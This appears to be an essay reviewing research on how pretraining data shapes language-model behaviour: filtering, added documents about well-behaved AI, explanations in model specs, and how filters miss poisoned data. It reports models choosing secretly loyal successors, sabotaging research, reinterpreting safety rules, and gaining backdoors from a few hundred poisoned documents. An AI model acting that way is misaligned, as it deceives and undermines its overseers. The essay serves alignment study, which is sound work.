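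The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous material when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. They also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within several hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt.

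O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information. They had a language model insert errors into the biology papers, one paper at a time, and mixed the results into the last part of pretraining. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that papers altered separately didn't combine into a coherent false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, by contrast, all the documents about a claim followed one description of a false world, and models came to believe most such claims. The comparison fits the idea that coherence matters, but the two projects differed in many other ways. The false papers may also have taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better on the test.

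### Why some toxic text can help

The benefit of removing insults and threats from training data is less clear. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality also weakened recognition, but it increased the amount of toxic text the model produced.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues that developers should sometimes keep toxic text in pretraining data. As the amount of toxic text grew, models represented toxicity more separately from other features. They initially wrote more toxic text, but standard methods for reducing toxicity then worked better on them. Too much toxic text, however, could make the models harder to correct.

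O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with their own success. Only a few documents contain the precise knowledge behind a dangerous laboratory technique, so removing them leaves the model with nothing to reconstruct it from. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can show without special knowledge, and the model may need toxic examples to learn what to avoid. Most political and moral stances are probably closer to toxicity. A filter could remove every article that argues for a party and still leave the associations that let a preference for country music shift the model's politics. Filtering can still affect a tendency, however, as experiments on text about AI show.

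### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. One model received ordinary text, and another received ordinary text with most documents that mentioned AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written documents, roughly 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI always chose well in one model's documents and always chose badly in the other's.

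The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action to choose from. In one, the model could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had written documents about similar situations, about 2,800 with good examples and 2,800 with bad ones. On these questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 31% with AI text removed and to 9% with the good examples added. On the 1,503 questions with no matching documents, the good examples also lowered the rate, from 40% to 6%.

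Bad examples raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and had no effect on the questions without matching documents. With two options, 51% is also about what a model would score by guessing. The bad examples had a much larger effect when the researchers added them only late in training. They put 500 million tokens of the machine-written text either only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The table gives the rates on the questions with matching documents, before and after the models learned to act as assistants.

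| AI documents | When added | Bad choices before assistant training | Bad choices after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| None added, AI text removed | – | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Good examples | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good examples | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good examples | At the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad examples | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad examples | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
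| Bad examples | At the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Late documents had the largest immediate effect, although they contained only about a tenth as many tokens. Assistant training on more than two million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers reduced the advantage of the good examples but didn't erase it, and the model that had seen them throughout did best. The model that had seen bad examples throughout ended up better behaved than the one with none added. Tice and colleagues suggest that early bad examples may make bad behaviour easier to correct, as with toxic text. Bad examples added later didn't have this benefit.

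The gains also persisted after further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, but they did not protect against harmful fine-tuning. All four models became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. The added documents also barely changed the models' scores on a test of ordinary personality traits, so their effect may have been fairly narrow.

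### Quantity or coherence?

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its consistency. Every good example showed an AI making the right choice and explained why it had avoided the other one, so adding documents also added consistent support for one kind of character. No model was trained on the same number of good examples with conflicting reasons.

The researchers added the good examples throughout training, both with and without removing the other text about AI. The removal sharply raised the good examples' share of all text about AI but left their number unchanged. It lowered the rate of bad choices only from 9.2% to 4.2%, and after assistant training it gave no advantage (15.6% with the removal and 13.2% without it). The number of good examples therefore seems to have mattered more than their share, although there was little room left for improvement.

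Quantity alone wasn't enough either. Tice and colleagues added 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories did much worse than the 500 million tokens of main documents used at the same stage. But they spent many words on plot and scenery and seldom involved the high-stakes choices in the test, so their lower relevance can explain the difference even if coherence played no part.

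A direct test would train models on two sets of documents with the same situations, choices and length. In one set, the AI would always decline to deceive people for the same reason, that they have a right to oversee it. In the other, the reason would vary between documents, and some reasons would conflict. If the models behaved equally well on new kinds of choice, the extra consistency would have made no difference.

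### Rebuttals and labels

A rebuttal raises the share of text that opposes a claim, but it usually repeats the claim as well, which is risky because models can miss the denial. Warning notices mostly failed in *Believe It or Not*, and *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) cites other work in which models failed to learn negations from their training data. The good examples about AI suggest a better form of rebuttal. They described the tempting bad option but also showed what the AI did instead and why.

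Rebuttals that look like the original documents can also act as contrasting data and tie the view to the group that holds it. Labels make this link deliberately, without requiring anyone to delete a view. But good behaviour can become tied to a label too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a story where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

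### Reasons or rules

Developers also have to decide what the text they add should contain. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models, and it plays a central part in their training. It replaced an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

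Explanations should help for two reasons. First, an explanation can connect many rules, so a model can work out what to do in a case none of them covers, like the eleventh question in the toy corpus. Second, separate rules can conflict. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set principles in developers' guidelines against each other, and found thousands of cases where the guidelines contradicted themselves or were ambiguous.

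Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training a model on right actions works better when the examples include good reasons. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could reach a goal by unethical means, and trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to use them. The rate of misaligned behaviour on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every set contained exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples didn't cause the difference.

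Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a user about the user's own dilemma worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the original kind. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have made the answers more consistent with one another, because it fitted them all to the same document, but it also improved their quality in other ways.

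These experiments compare reasons with bare examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing reasons with rules. The researchers wrote three guides based on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many narrower rules and was as long as the second. They trained each model on documents about one guide and then on examples of good behaviour, using the same amount of text for each guide.

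Both longer guides reduced misaligned behaviour compared with the bare rules. Explanations worked better against one particular fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action:

| Model | Five rules only | More specific rules added | Explanations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

This is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the advantage of explanations. But more detailed rules also helped, so the result doesn't show that developers should leave them out.

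Li and colleagues also showed that a stated reason can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They first trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both models on identical examples of those preferences. The first model came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American political opinions.

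### How far the reasons carry

Some of the benefit of adding reasons may come from something other than their content. In a much simpler experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. The rate rose to 94.5% when every training solution also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}". But it rose to 62.5% when the added sentence said only that the question came from a larger set of problems. The researchers can't explain the second increase. The sentence about boxes is also closer to a rule than a reason, since it doesn't say why anyone should box an answer.

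A few clear examples can also outweigh reasons. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, followed by 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit first cut this to 13%. The model could still recite and endorse the charter about as well as before.

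The 164 examples were the only ones that showed what to do when the motives conflict, and all of them favoured profit. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well. This case therefore doesn't show that share hardly matters, because profit's share of the relevant examples was high. The composition of the whole set can mislead someone selecting data if most of it is neutral on the point at issue.

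Baines and colleagues also trained models on examples that covered only five of the charter's seven rules. Documents about the whole charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them. Agreement with a larger set of principles therefore helped a model apply rules it hadn't practised, but only weakly.

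Training a model on documents that explain a view may still make the view last longer under further training. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of the models Li and colleagues had released and trained them further on unrelated examples. The model originally trained only on example answers lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour, while the one trained on explanatory documents before the example answers lost up to 39%. The comparison uses one run per model.

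### Why single documents can mislead a filter

Most filters score each document separately, but many of the effects in these experiments depend on how documents relate to one another. Suppose two collections each contain 1,000 worked solutions, 300 of them wrong. In one the mistakes are random, and in the other they all come from the same false rule. A filter that checks solutions one by one gives both collections the same score, although the coherent errors would do more harm. It would have to compare the mistakes with one another to find the rule.

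A single document may also contain nothing wrong. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A screen for partisan language would likewise have passed all 200 economics answers that shifted GPT-4.1's politics.

Testing data sources separately can miss behaviours that appear only when the sources are mixed, as it would have with Clarke and colleagues' poisoned and clean number lists. A developer who adds clean text to dilute a suspicious source could therefore make a hidden behaviour stronger. Removing most of a harmful set may also achieve little if enough remains. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor, a filter that catches 70% of 1,000 such documents leaves 300.

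Developers could instead look for groups of documents that make the same unusual claim, or train small models on the planned mixture and test them before the main run. Small models are an imperfect guide because several of the effects, such as learning to discount an unreliable source, were stronger in larger models.

### What minorities could lose

A detector that searches for coordinated errors can also remove the writing of honest minorities. Planted documents would be rare, agree closely with one another and contradict most other text, but the writings of a small religious community may fit the same description. Suppose a corpus contains 250 planted documents and 5,000 from such communities. A detector that catches 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 10% of the others would remove 225 planted documents and 500 legitimate ones.

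A filter that favors documents that agree with other sources would do more damage. In the toy corpus, it could remove all the dissenting documents, including those that consistently gave things to the neediest applicant. As with censorship, the remaining text would look more consistent. The filter might improve accuracy on settled facts, but on moral and political questions it would treat the majority's opinion as correct.

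Filters that remove rare text most affect groups whose text is already close to the minimum a model needs to learn from it. Removing a tenth of the text that expresses a common view makes little difference, but removing a tenth of a small community's text could leave too little for the model to learn from.

Lists of forbidden words have their own biases. O'Brien and colleagues cite cultural bias in content moderation as a known problem with filtering. For instance, a list of slurs also catches text by people who use the words about themselves or describe the abuse they have received. Broad lists can also catch text with little connection to their target. Tice and colleagues wanted to remove nearly all negative text about AI, and the list they used flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. In midtraining, it caught a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking but included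 a remark about humans fighting another intelligent species.

Keeping unusual documents and labelling their source would avoid much of this loss. A model could then learn an unusual view and who holds it, although the view would probably still rarely appear in answers unless people asked for it. If a developer removes text, members of the affected communities could write test questions to compare models trained with and without it. General ability tests are unlikely to detect the loss of a view that few people hold.
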